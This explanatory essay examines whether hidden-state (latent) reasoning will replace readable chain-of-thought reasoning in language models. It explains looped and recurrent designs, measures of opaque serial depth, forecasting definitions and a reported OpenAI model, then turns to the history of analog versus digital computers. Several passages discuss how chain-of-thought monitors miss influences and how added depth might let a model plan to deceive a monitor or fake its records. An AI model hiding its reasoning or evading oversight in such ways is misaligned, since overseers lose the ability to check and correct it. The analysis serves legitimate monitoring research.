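# Forecasting whether hidden reasoning will replace readable reasoning in AI: lessons from earlier contests between computer designs

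## Reasoning in text and reasoning in hidden states

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do much of their hardest work by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT), and both people and monitoring software can read it. In latent reasoning, a model instead takes several steps in its internal numbers without writing them out. Some researchers call the extreme form "neuralese". Several research groups have built models that move in this direction, hoping for cheaper or better answers. If the leading AI companies followed them, people would no longer be able to read much of the reasoning they can read now.

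### How a model produces a token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes the procedure for lay readers. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and sends the lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention), does further arithmetic on each position separately, and adds the results to the list it received. The lists inside the stack are the hidden states. The model uses the last hidden state, at the top of the stack, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then picks one.

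That single trip up the stack is called a forward pass. The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text, then starts the next pass at the bottom of the stack with the longer text as its input. It repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end.

A chain of thought uses the same loop to produce intermediate steps. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, works out that the product is 25, writes down 3 and 7, checks both conditions and answers. The failed attempt stays in the text, where later passes can use it.

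### Why models write out their steps

Consider a slightly longer sum: 3 is doubled, increased by 5, multiplied by 4, reduced by 9 and divided by 7. The intermediate results are 6, 11, 44 and 35, and the answer is 5. Each operation needs the result of the one before it. Imagine a model with three layers, each able to do one operation. In one pass, it gets only as far as 44. If it writes "6" and starts a new pass, it needs only one operation to reach 11, and it can continue this way to the end. By writing down each result, the same three-layer model could do a hundred operations.

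Real layers do far more than one operation each, and a network can also combine a rule such as "double it, add 5" with the next rule before it has the starting number. By combining rules in pairs, it can handle five operations in three rounds and a hundred in seven. But longer problems still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this intuition in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. Assuming that two standard classes of circuits (TC⁰ and NC¹) differ, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length without writing out steps. A transformer with five layers can do it if it writes out the derivation. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the benefit depends on how many steps the model writes. A chain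 that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems.

Experiments agree with the theory. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine a long string of reshuffles of five objects, a task with 60 possible answers and no known shortcut for a shallow network. Models that wrote the running result after every reshuffle solved every length tested, from 8 reshuffles to 128. When the researchers erased the written chain before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Larger open models lost 52 to 82 percentage points on competition mathematics when their chains were removed. The model needs some way to carry results from one pass to the next, and it learned to do so in English, but the proofs don't require a language that humans understand.

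A transformer that reasons in text can send only a little information from its upper layers back to its lower ones. It keeps many intermediate results from earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, but as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a result computed at one layer can be read only by the layers above it. To return to the bottom of the stack for more work, the result has to pass through the chosen token. In a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that token carries at most 16 bits, while the hidden state may hold thousands of numbers.

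Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring a model's opaque serial depth, the longest run of sequential computation that does not pass through something a person can read. In an ordinary transformer, that run is one forward pass. They count it in elementary operations and get upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they examined and 11,662 for the largest. Counting layers is cruder but easier to follow. A 50-layer transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning does 50,000 layers of work in sequence and produces a readable token after every 50 layers.

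### Looping the layers

A model can add depth by running the same layers several times before producing each token. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a model that applies one block repeatedly and can learn to stop earlier at some positions than at others. These models are now called looped transformers or recurrent-depth models.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model that reasons in hidden states. It has 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and only eight layers. Two layers encode the text, four form a block that repeats, and two turn the result into a token. With 32 repetitions, the model does the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block starts from random numbers and receives the encoded text again on every loop, which keeps the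 calculation stable. Its designers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how long it works on each token.

In Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, a small component called an exit gate learns when to stop. After each loop, it estimates the probability that the model should stop there, and looping ends once the accumulated probability passes a threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that the gate is hard to train because later loops tend to do better, so they attract more of the training and improve further, until the gate always picks the last one. To counter this, they added a term to the training objective that rewards spreading the choice across loops. Even so, Raschka notes that the released software seems to run all four loops every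 time.

A reader can still see every token a looped model writes, including a full chain of thought if there is one. For this reason, Raschka doubts that looping hides much reasoning, including in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which press reports describe as a looped model. He is probably right when there are only a few loops. Running a 50-layer stack four times puts 200 layers instead of 50 between one readable token and the next, but that is still a fixed limit. His conclusion would no longer hold if a company ran thousands of loops per token.

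### Passing on a hidden state

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", can reason without writing tokens. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) started from GPT-2, a small early model, and gave it two modes. In language mode it works as usual. In latent mode it uses the final hidden state from one pass directly as the input to the next, in place of a token's embedding. Special markers open and close the latent stretch. On the sum above, an ordinary model might write 6, 11, 44 and 35 before its answer, whereas Coconut would feed a few lists of numbers back into itself and then write 5.

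Training begins with ordinary written solutions. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or more latent steps, then the first two written steps, and so on, scoring the model only on the remaining text. Nothing in this procedure makes a latent step encode the written step it replaced. Hao and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model may find something better than the human steps. But it also means a reader can't assume that the third latent step corresponds to the third step of a written solution.

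When a model reasons in hidden states, an observer can still see the question, the number of latent steps and any text that follows them. Researchers can also apply the model's output layer to a hidden state to find the tokens closest to it. Hao and colleagues probed Coconut in a similar way and concluded that one latent step can hold several possible next moves at once. A forum essay, *Reflections on Neuralese*, argues that such translations are limited because a hidden state helps the model only to the extent that it carries information a token cannot, and the translation discards that information. This seems right as an argument against complete translation, but a monitor may need much less, perhaps only the topic of a step.

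The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues is a hybrid, and perhaps the more confusing case for a reader. It chooses a token at every step, then feeds both the token and the previous hidden state into the next pass. The text looks normal and has no gaps, but the hidden state also carries unreadable results from one pass to the next. Wang and colleagues correctly say that this adds no sequential depth to text generation as a whole. Generating 1,000 tokens through 50 layers takes 50,000 layers of work with or without the extra channel. But the channel allows more of that work to happen without passing through readable text. The longest unreadable run is 50 layers in the ordinary model and can be all 50,000 in the hybrid.

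### Text that turns into shorthand

Written reasoning can also become unreadable without any change in the model's design. Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model is rewarded for a correct final answer, regardless of the text that leads to it. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this kind of training does not limit how far the text can move from human language. Training on example solutions does limit it, because the examples stay fixed.

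They collect several cases of drift in reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its working, and a penalty against mixing made the text more readable but hurt performance. The evaluation group METR found lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Drift can also be hard to notice, as when one small model in their own experiments used ordinary English about the cost of a dog to refer to the cost of grooming the dog. Separate training runs from the same starting model developed different habits, so a monitor that has learned one model's shorthand may not be able to follow another's.

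Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. This result is weaker than it sounds because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that gets better at problems people usually get wrong therefore counts as drifting, regardless of what its reasoning looks like. They don't establish how much drift a useful gain requires.

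In this case, the reader has every token but may still not know what the tokens mean. Opaque serial depth, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define it in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, deliberately leaves this problem out. They treat a token as readable if the model learned it from human-understandable material and nobody has since enlarged the vocabulary or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Tokens still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the text turns to gibberish. A company can apply this rule before training starts, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

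### What each design saves

A design may be efficient in some senses and inefficient in others. The table compares each design with the same transformer run in the ordinary way.

| Design | Training compute | Memory in use | Delay | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer written reasoning | No extra cost per token | Cache grows with every token | One pass per token | Many |
| Looped layers | Rises with the number of loops | No extra weights; cache rises with loops | Rises with loops | May fall |
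| Hidden state in place of a token | Extra passes, one after another | Cache grows with every latent step | One pass per latent step | Falls |
| Hidden state beside a token | Extra passes over the whole text | Almost unchanged | Under 1% more per token | May fall |

Looping saves memory on weights but uses more for the cache. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 blocks twice. It stores the weights of 22 blocks but needs the cache of 44 and about as much computation. When its designers tried sharing one cache between the two rounds, the model got worse. Geiping and colleagues nevertheless list lower memory use among the advantages of looping, while *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that a cache which grows with every loop makes many such models impractical on small devices. The two claims have different baselines. With four loops, 1,000 tokens fill as much cache as 4,000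 tokens in the unlooped model. If the unlooped model would have written 5,000 tokens to reach the same answer, looping uses less cache; if it would have written 3,000, looping uses more. The same arithmetic applies roughly to delay.

Any design that passes hidden states from token to token is also harder to train. When a model trains on existing text, every token is already there, so the hardware can process all positions at once. But the hidden state passed to each position does not exist until the model has computed the position before it. Coconut therefore needs n + 1 passes in sequence for n latent steps. Wang and colleagues found an approximation that needs fewer sequential passes. They run the whole text through the model, shift all the hidden states along by one position, and run it again. Three rounds were enough for the states to settle, and they left the extra rounds until late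 in training. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for a closely related design, in which training takes more compute per token but generating each token with the finished model takes the same amount as before. A company that expects to serve billions of answers might accept the extra training compute, but a laboratory short of it might not.

### Legibility and monitorability

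Legibility is how well a person can understand a model's working steps by reading them. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer things about the model's behaviour from what it observes. A chain of thought can be legible without being monitorable, because a clear text may leave out something that affected the model's behaviour.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore score two properties from 0 to 4: legibility, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A chain in a foreign language can score low on legibility but get full marks on coverage, since a translator would find every step there. Five models from 2025 scored above 95% on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five, did the scoring, which covered only correct answers to hard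 problems. A second scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, gave similar results.

High scores of this kind do not show whether a monitor will catch a particular influence. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave open models difficult medical cases with and without particular facts about the patient, and measured how much more often the models gave the right diagnosis when a fact was included. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the model could not have made up the reasoning after reaching its answer. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

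The researchers use a patient's sex as a harmless stand-in for influences a monitor would want to detect. Their explanation is that a single fact can change an answer within one or a few passes, even when the rest of the problem needs pages of written reasoning. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the behavior being monitored itself needs many passes in a row, provided that the model isn't writing gibberish or controlling what it reveals. If this hypothesis holds, reading a model's text is a poor way to catch small biases and a better way to catch long plans, and it becomes less effective as designers let models do longer runs of computation without writing.

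Forcing each result through a single token takes time and computation and may discard useful information, but it also gives people something to check. A company that lets its models pass more information between steps may get more reasoning for its money, but it loses some or all of its ability to check that reasoning. Companies also have reasons to hold back besides wanting to see what their models are doing. Hao told Quanta Magazine that latent reasoning might take a while to become mainstream because the leading companies had invested heavily in the existing designs and would have to re-engineer them.

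## Stating the question and scoring a past prediction

Hao's expectation that latent reasoning might take a while to become mainstream sounds reasonable but is too vague to score. "Mainstream" might mean that one leading company uses it or that all of them do, and "a while" could be two years or twenty. To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a rule for how widely the design must spread, and a definition of latent reasoning that a referee could apply to a given model. Researchers and forecasters have written several definitions, which classify some existing models differently.

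### Counting operations between readable tokens

Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?* asks this question about the first publicly announced AI that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold. Roger counts such a system as primarily using text if it never does more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing the result through words or pieces of words, and if it uses at least a million operations in a row to produce its answer. The words must make sense to at least some people, but they need not describe the reasoning accurately.

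Roger counts only "heavy" operations such as matrix multiplications. He assumes four per layer, which gives about 400 per forward pass for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. For scale, he assumes a human neuron takes a millisecond to respond, so a brain could do 100,000 operations in a row in 100 seconds.

Because of the second condition, a "no" on Roger's question wouldn't necessarily mean that latent reasoning had won. GPT-3 would have to write 2,500 tokens to reach a million operations. A system that sped up research with shorter answers would fail the test even if it never reasoned in hidden states.

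Rauno Arike (2025), in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, borrows the definition but lowers the limit to 10,000, because current reasoning models do at most about 500 heavy operations per pass and 100,000 would already be a drastic change. His example is Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model with 94 layers. He counts five operations per layer, or 470 per pass. By that count, the model could run through all its layers 21 times between readable tokens and stay within Arike's limit, or 212 times and stay within Roger's limit of 100,000. Counting four operations per layer, as Roger does, raises these figures to 26 and 265, a small change compared with the tenfold difference between the limits.

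Published looped models fall far short of both limits. Huginn, the deepest of them, has run with up to 64 loops, giving it 260 layers, or 1,300 operations at five per layer. In designs that pass a hidden state from token to token, however, the number of operations can keep growing. A 50-layer model of that kind adds 250 operations with every token, so it reaches 10,000 after 40 tokens and 100,000 after 400, which is a few paragraphs of text.

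### Counting elementary steps

Arike and Roger disagree about how many operations an attention step contains, and a new design could raise many more such disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid them by breaking everything into elementary operations with at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers then takes three rounds: four sums of pairs, two sums of the results, and a final sum. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition and the function, which adds 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which adds 3 and brings the total depth to 9.

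Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds. Opaque serial depth is this depth measured along the longest path between readable points. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, T tokens and D numbers in each hidden state, it grows roughly as L × (log T + log D). If the chain of thought is latent, the depth is multiplied by the number of latent steps. If a model can also save hidden states in a permanent memory, work on them later and save them again, then L, T and D no longer limit the depth.

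Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable. Sheffield and colleagues supply the rule described earlier, under which tokens stay readable if the model learned them from human material and nobody has repurposed them. Redwood Research, the group they work for, gives an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer under this rule:

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with each logarithm rounded up.

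A transformer with 94 layers, 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and a context of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 94 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 7,520. Arike's method gives 470 for a model with the same number of layers, so one heavy operation equals about 16 elementary ones. At that rate, Arike's limit is about 160,000 elementary steps and Roger's is about 1.6 million. Redwood found no open model with a written chain of thought that was deeper than 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice that deep. Even Arike's limit, the stricter of the two, is more than nine times the depth of any of these open models.

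Depth figures from different teams can't be compared directly, even when both count elementary steps. Redwood counts more work as a single step, so it gets 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. Redwood therefore recommends that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

The measure can also overstate depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps to its depth. Redwood concedes that this calculation couldn't support any dangerous reasoning and calls the result a flaw in its definition. The error is still small compared with the changes the measure is meant to detect, since 1,000 latent steps would make a model 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. Redwood estimates from the trend in open models that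 depth ordinarily grows by only about 22% a year, so a sudden jump should be easy to see if companies publish the numbers.

### What the prediction markets ask

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) set up prediction markets on the question. People bet on an outcome, and the price serves as a forecast. These markets have no numerical limit. According to *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* (SOTA means state of the art), a model qualifies if its design lets a hidden state pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token or another discrete symbol. A model that writes tokens also qualifies if a connection feeds its hidden states back into earlier layers.

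This wording is clear enough for Coconut, which the market gives as an example, but it is hard to apply to looped models. Huginn's users can choose the number of loops, so it probably qualifies. A model that always runs its layers twice also feeds hidden states back into earlier layers, but only once, which is hardly an arbitrary number of times. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, poses a similar problem because some of its layers update a hidden summary as each token arrives. Someone applying the wording literally might say that this summary goes through part of the network arbitrarily often. But Redwood finds only a moderate increase in depth, because the updates can mostly be computed in parallel.

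The definitions also differ on unreadable text. In a method called abstract chain of thought, the model reasons in invented tokens that have no human meaning. The market's definition excludes this method because the tokens are discrete, whereas Redwood's counts every invented token as part of one long unreadable run. The table compares the definitions on this design and four others.

| Design | Can it exceed Roger's or Arike's limit? | Does it meet the market's wording? | Depth under Redwood's rule |
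|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens that have drifted into gibberish | Arguably, since the words must make sense to someone | No | Unchanged |
| Invented tokens | Yes, after enough of them | No | Multiplied by the number of tokens |
| Four fixed loops plus written reasoning | No | Unclear | Up to four times that of one pass |
| A loop count the user can set | Only at high settings | Yes | Rises with the setting |
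| Hidden state passed from token to token | Yes, after enough tokens | Yes | Multiplied by the number of tokens |

Another market, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"?*, runs to the end of 2030 and resolves to yes if people cannot follow the model's thinking, whatever its design. This is closer to what most people are worried about, but an ordinary transformer could satisfy it if its text had turned to gibberish, which its owner might fix with a little more training. Someone forecasting a contest between designs should count this kind of drift separately.

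### One model, all models or most of the computing

One of Schulz's markets covers the first leading model to use latent reasoning, and another, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, covers the date when every leading model does. "Leading" means roughly the best three to five models, including any that a company uses only internally for real work. The first event needs only one company to take the risk, but the second needs every company to follow, so a single holdout could delay it for years even if hardly anyone used that company's model.

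Neither market measures whether latent reasoning has replaced readable reasoning. A better question would be which design does most of the world's AI reasoning, measured by computing power. If one of the five leading models reasons in hidden states and accounts for 60% of this computing, then at least one model has switched and not all have, but most reasoning is already latent. If that model had only 5% of the computing, both markets would resolve the same way, though most reasoning would still be readable.

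The share has to be counted answer by answer, because even an ordinary transformer does nearly all its arithmetic in hidden states. A workable rule is to count an answer, and all the computing spent on it, as latent if the model exceeded some limit while producing it.

Arike's limit of 10,000 heavy operations is sensible because small disagreements about counting are unlikely to change the result. The limit is about twenty times the depth of one pass through a very deep ordinary transformer and well beyond any published looped model, but a model that passes hidden states between tokens would exceed it within a paragraph. With Redwood's rule for what is readable, there are three questions to answer for a given date: whether companies ordinarily run one leading model beyond 10,000 operations between readable tokens, whether they do so with all leading models, and whether answers produced this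 way use more than half of all reasoning compute.

### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used recurrent depth. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's statement.

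Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, writes that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer. This is wrong, since a looped model can write as long a chain of thought as any other. Kahn also treats it as established that Astra uses looping, which may well be right but has no official confirmation. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would be equally true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

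Astra falls well short of both numerical limits if Pachocki's figure describes the whole unreadable path. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, but a model twice as deep would pass Arike's limit only if GPT-4's depth exceeded 5,000 heavy operations, more than ten times the depth of Qwen3-235B. Arike (2026) guesses in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that Astra runs three or four loops.

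It is unclear how the market's wording applies, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the number of loops can change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that Pachocki's statement was consistent with the number being a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He also asked whether a little extra training would let Astra make good use of more loops, and whether the design would make it natural to add many more in a future model. If any of these is true, the design is closer to latent reasoning than its current depth suggests.

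A factor of two is also less reassuring because the comparison is with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the ordinary growth rate of 22% a year, depth would take about five and a half years to triple. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and its greater depth may be part of the reason, though Redwood says the cause is unclear.

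Pachocki also didn't specify whether he was measuring depth per token or over a whole answer. The two are the same in an ordinary transformer but can differ in a looped one. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory in Huginn that lets early loops on one token read results stored by later loops on previous tokens. Hidden results can then pass through more and more layers as the text grows, even with a cap on loops per token. We don't know whether Astra does anything similar.

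Many of the critics Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Redwood wants companies to publish regular, externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their designs allow. Until they do, anyone resolving a forecast will have to rely on leaks and short statements like Pachocki's.

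### What a depth limit guarantees

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to the idea that a company can make a model safe by having it write a token every so often. After talking to experts on circuit complexity, he concluded that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". Arike takes him to mean hundreds of layers.

Irving is clearly right about some problems. The proofs described earlier concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a small increase in depth lets a model handle much longer inputs when it must track a changing situation or follow a chain of linked facts. This is the trick of combining rules in pairs, which handled a hundred operations in seven rounds. Each extra round doubles the number of operations, so 20 rounds can handle more than a million. A limit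 of several hundred layers would hardly constrain a model on problems like these.

Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is planning a series of actions with uncertain results. If some widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general. How useful a depth limit is therefore depends on whether working out how to deceive a monitor is more like tracking a situation or more like planning, and the theory doesn't show which it is.

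The available measurements don't settle it either. Arike cites research on the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it with 50% success without writing any reasoning. Among open models, this horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. If that held exactly, a model with twice the layers could do tasks about six times as long, though Arike has little confidence in the precise figure. Arike also reports Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a test called SHADE-Arena. Both estimates are for adding new layers, and Arike expects repeating the same layers to help less.

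Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would be enough for a model to plan a reliable way of faking its records, but thinks ten or twenty times might be. A model could reach that point before it crossed his 10,000-operation limit. The limit is useful for detecting a change of design, but a company shouldn't treat it as a safety threshold.

### Scoring the arguments in past contests

Each earlier contest between computer designs also needs a measure of success and a date before anyone can say who was right, because a design can win in one market and lose in another. The arguments should come from the best advocates on each side, in documents written before the outcome was clear. Afterwards, people tend to remember the winners' best arguments and the losers' worst ones. Losing arguments need to be included because winning arguments alone can't show how often the same kind of argument failed.

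Each prediction then gets four separate scores. Direction is whether the favoured design gained the share its advocate expected. Date is whether this happened at about the predicted time, and an advocate who said only "eventually" gets no date score. Form is whether the winner was the pure design the advocate described or a hybrid that took important parts from its rival. Reason is whether the advocate's argument explains the result. This is the hardest to score because it needs evidence from outside the argument, such as prices, measurements or the records of people who chose between the designs.

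Astra is an example of why the scores have to be separate. In 2025, Arike listed an argument that designs with recurrence would become more attractive as companies spent more of their computing on reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. Recurrence makes the initial stage much less efficient but does less harm later. If Astra is looped, the argument has so far been right about direction, though it gave no date. The form would be a hybrid, since Astra still writes out its reasoning, and Arike's definition of neuralese would exclude it. The reason is still uncertain. Arike suggests that the shift in training might explain OpenAI's choice, but also wonders whether it had to do with training many agents together.

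The same efficiency argument was also one of the best for keeping readable reasoning. It applies to models that pass hidden states from one token to the next, and no leading company is known to have adopted one. But it gave little reason to expect companies to avoid looped models, which can still process all the tokens of a training text at once. An advocate of readable text could have been right about the obstacle and still have overlooked looped models.

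## Analog against digital computers

An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities, such as voltages or the angle of a shaft, and calculates by letting those quantities act on one another. A digital computer represents numbers as strings of digits and calculates by applying rules to the digits. The two competed for scientific and engineering work from the 1940s to the 1970s, and digital machines ended up with nearly all of it.

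The contest between analog and digital computers is relevant to hidden reasoning because a hidden state consists of finely graded numbers, like an analog signal, while a token is one of a fixed set of symbols, like a digital one. The likeness is imperfect because computers store hidden states as digits too, so electrical noise doesn't blur them as it blurs a voltage in an analog computer.

### A damped spring on both machines

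Take a weight of one kilogram on a spring. The spring pulls it back with a force of 1 newton for every metre of displacement, and friction resists with 0.2 newtons for every metre per second of speed. If x is the displacement and v the velocity, the acceleration is

a = −0.2v − x.

Velocity is the running total of acceleration over time, and displacement is the running total of velocity. Computing a running total like this is called integration. Electronic analog computers did it with an operational amplifier, a component that Bissell's *A great disappearing act* (2004) traces to American long-distance telephone lines. With a resistor and a capacitor attached, the amplifier's output voltage is the running total of its input, with the sign reversed. With only resistors attached, the amplifier adds voltages or multiplies them by a constant, also reversing the sign. A potentiometer, a resistor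 with a knob, multiplies a voltage by a fraction.

Simulating the spring takes three amplifiers. The first integrates the acceleration and gives −v, the second integrates −v and gives x, and the third reverses the sign of x. A potentiometer set to 0.2 turns −v into −0.2v. Two wires carry −0.2v and −x back to the first amplifier, which adds them as it integrates. Their sum is the acceleration, so the circuit satisfies the equation. The operator charges the second amplifier's capacitor to a voltage that represents the starting displacement, starts the circuit and watches x swing up and down on a screen. Turning the potentiometer's knob changes the friction. Smaller capacitors make the model run faster than the real spring.

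A digital computer divides time into steps. Suppose the weight starts one metre from its resting position and each step lasts a tenth of a second. The acceleration is −1, so after one step the velocity is −0.1, while the displacement is still 1 because the weight was not yet moving. The acceleration is now 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. After the second step the velocity is −0.198 and the displacement is 0.99, whereas the correct displacement is about 0.98. Over a long run, this crude method makes the swings die away at half the correct rate. Steps of a hundredth of a second reduce the error in the rate to about 5% but require ten times the work. More sophisticated formulas are more accurate.

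All the voltages in the analog circuit change at once, so a larger problem needs more amplifiers but not more time. A digital machine that does one operation after another takes longer as the problem grows.

### What each side argued

The debate over analog and digital computing predates electronics. In the late nineteenth century, Hele Shaw, a professor in London, gave a paper on mechanical integrators, which add up a changing quantity using a wheel that runs on a turning disc. Henry Babbage, whose father Charles had designed digital calculating engines, replied that reliable arithmetical machines would make all but the simplest integrators obsolete. He said arithmetical machines were perfectly accurate and gave every operator the same result. Shaw answered that the two kinds of machine did different work, and that every attempt to handle continuously varying quantities with trains of gearwheels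 had failed. Care, in *A Chronology of Analogue Computing*, judges that Babbage was right in the long term but that Shaw's view prevailed for more than 50 years.

After the Second World War, the best argument for analog was speed. Engineers at Project Cyclone, a US Navy programme, simulated the flight of a guided missile in about a minute on analog equipment. A digital check of the same problem took 60 to 130 hours, according to figures from the historian James Small, which Bissell quotes. *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* (Owens, 1986) points out that even MIT's differential analyzer, a mechanical analog machine of shafts and discs, computed trajectories significantly faster than two of the first digital machines, the Harvard Mark I and a relay computer from Bell. Low cost was another attraction at a time when digital computers were expensive, according to the Computer History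 Museum's *Choosing Analog*.

Analog engineers admitted that their answers were less exact than digital ones but denied that this mattered. Arthur Rubin, who worked for the leading analog manufacturer, recalls in his 1970 survey *Analog/hybrid* that in the early 1950s parts were accurate to about 1% and whole solutions to about 5%. Experienced users thought this was enough because they often knew their input data only to within a factor of two.

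The case for digital computers rested partly on their flexibility. In their 1947 patent application for ENIAC, the first programmable electronic digital computer, John Mauchly and Presper Eckert conceded that machines like the differential analyzer were "exceedingly rapid" but objected that they could solve only a limited class of problems. They wrote that the army was using a supersonic wind tunnel about 30% of the time as, in effect, an analog computer for solving airflow equations. They said ENIAC was flexible enough to make such experiments unnecessary.

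Early analog machines were slow to switch from one problem to another. Rubin describes getting a complete solution in 5 milliseconds and then waiting several days to set up the next problem, because the machines had no patch panel for plugging in new connections. Later machines had one, but he still traced analog's reputation for inflexibility to slow changeovers.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that digital machines had the advantage in precision. When any analog machine multiplies two numbers, he said, it gives the product plus a small unknown amount of noise. A digital machine also makes errors, because it has to round its results, so the two differ only in how much error they make. But an analog machine could easily reach a precision of one part in a thousand, could reach one in a hundred thousand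 only with great difficulty, and could not reach one in a million at all. A digital machine needs only more digits to become more precise. Going from three decimal places to four makes it a third larger, and going from ten to eleven makes it only a tenth larger.

These percentages are increases in the length of the number, and the work of addition grows by about the same proportion. For multiplication, von Neumann counted one step for every pair of digits. By that count, going from three digits to four raises the work from 9 steps to 16, or 78%, and going from ten to eleven raises it by 21%. The conclusion still holds, because each extra digit adds proportionately less work than the one before.

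### The cost of one more bit

In modern circuit theory, thermal noise is one reason precision takes so much energy in analog machines. Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. Engineers can tell two voltage levels apart only if the gap between them is larger than this fluctuation. One more bit of precision doubles the number of levels, so if the voltage range stays the same, the noise has to fall by half. That requires four times the capacitance, which takes four times the energy to charge. Doubling the voltage range instead also quadruples the energy, because energy grows with the square of the voltage.

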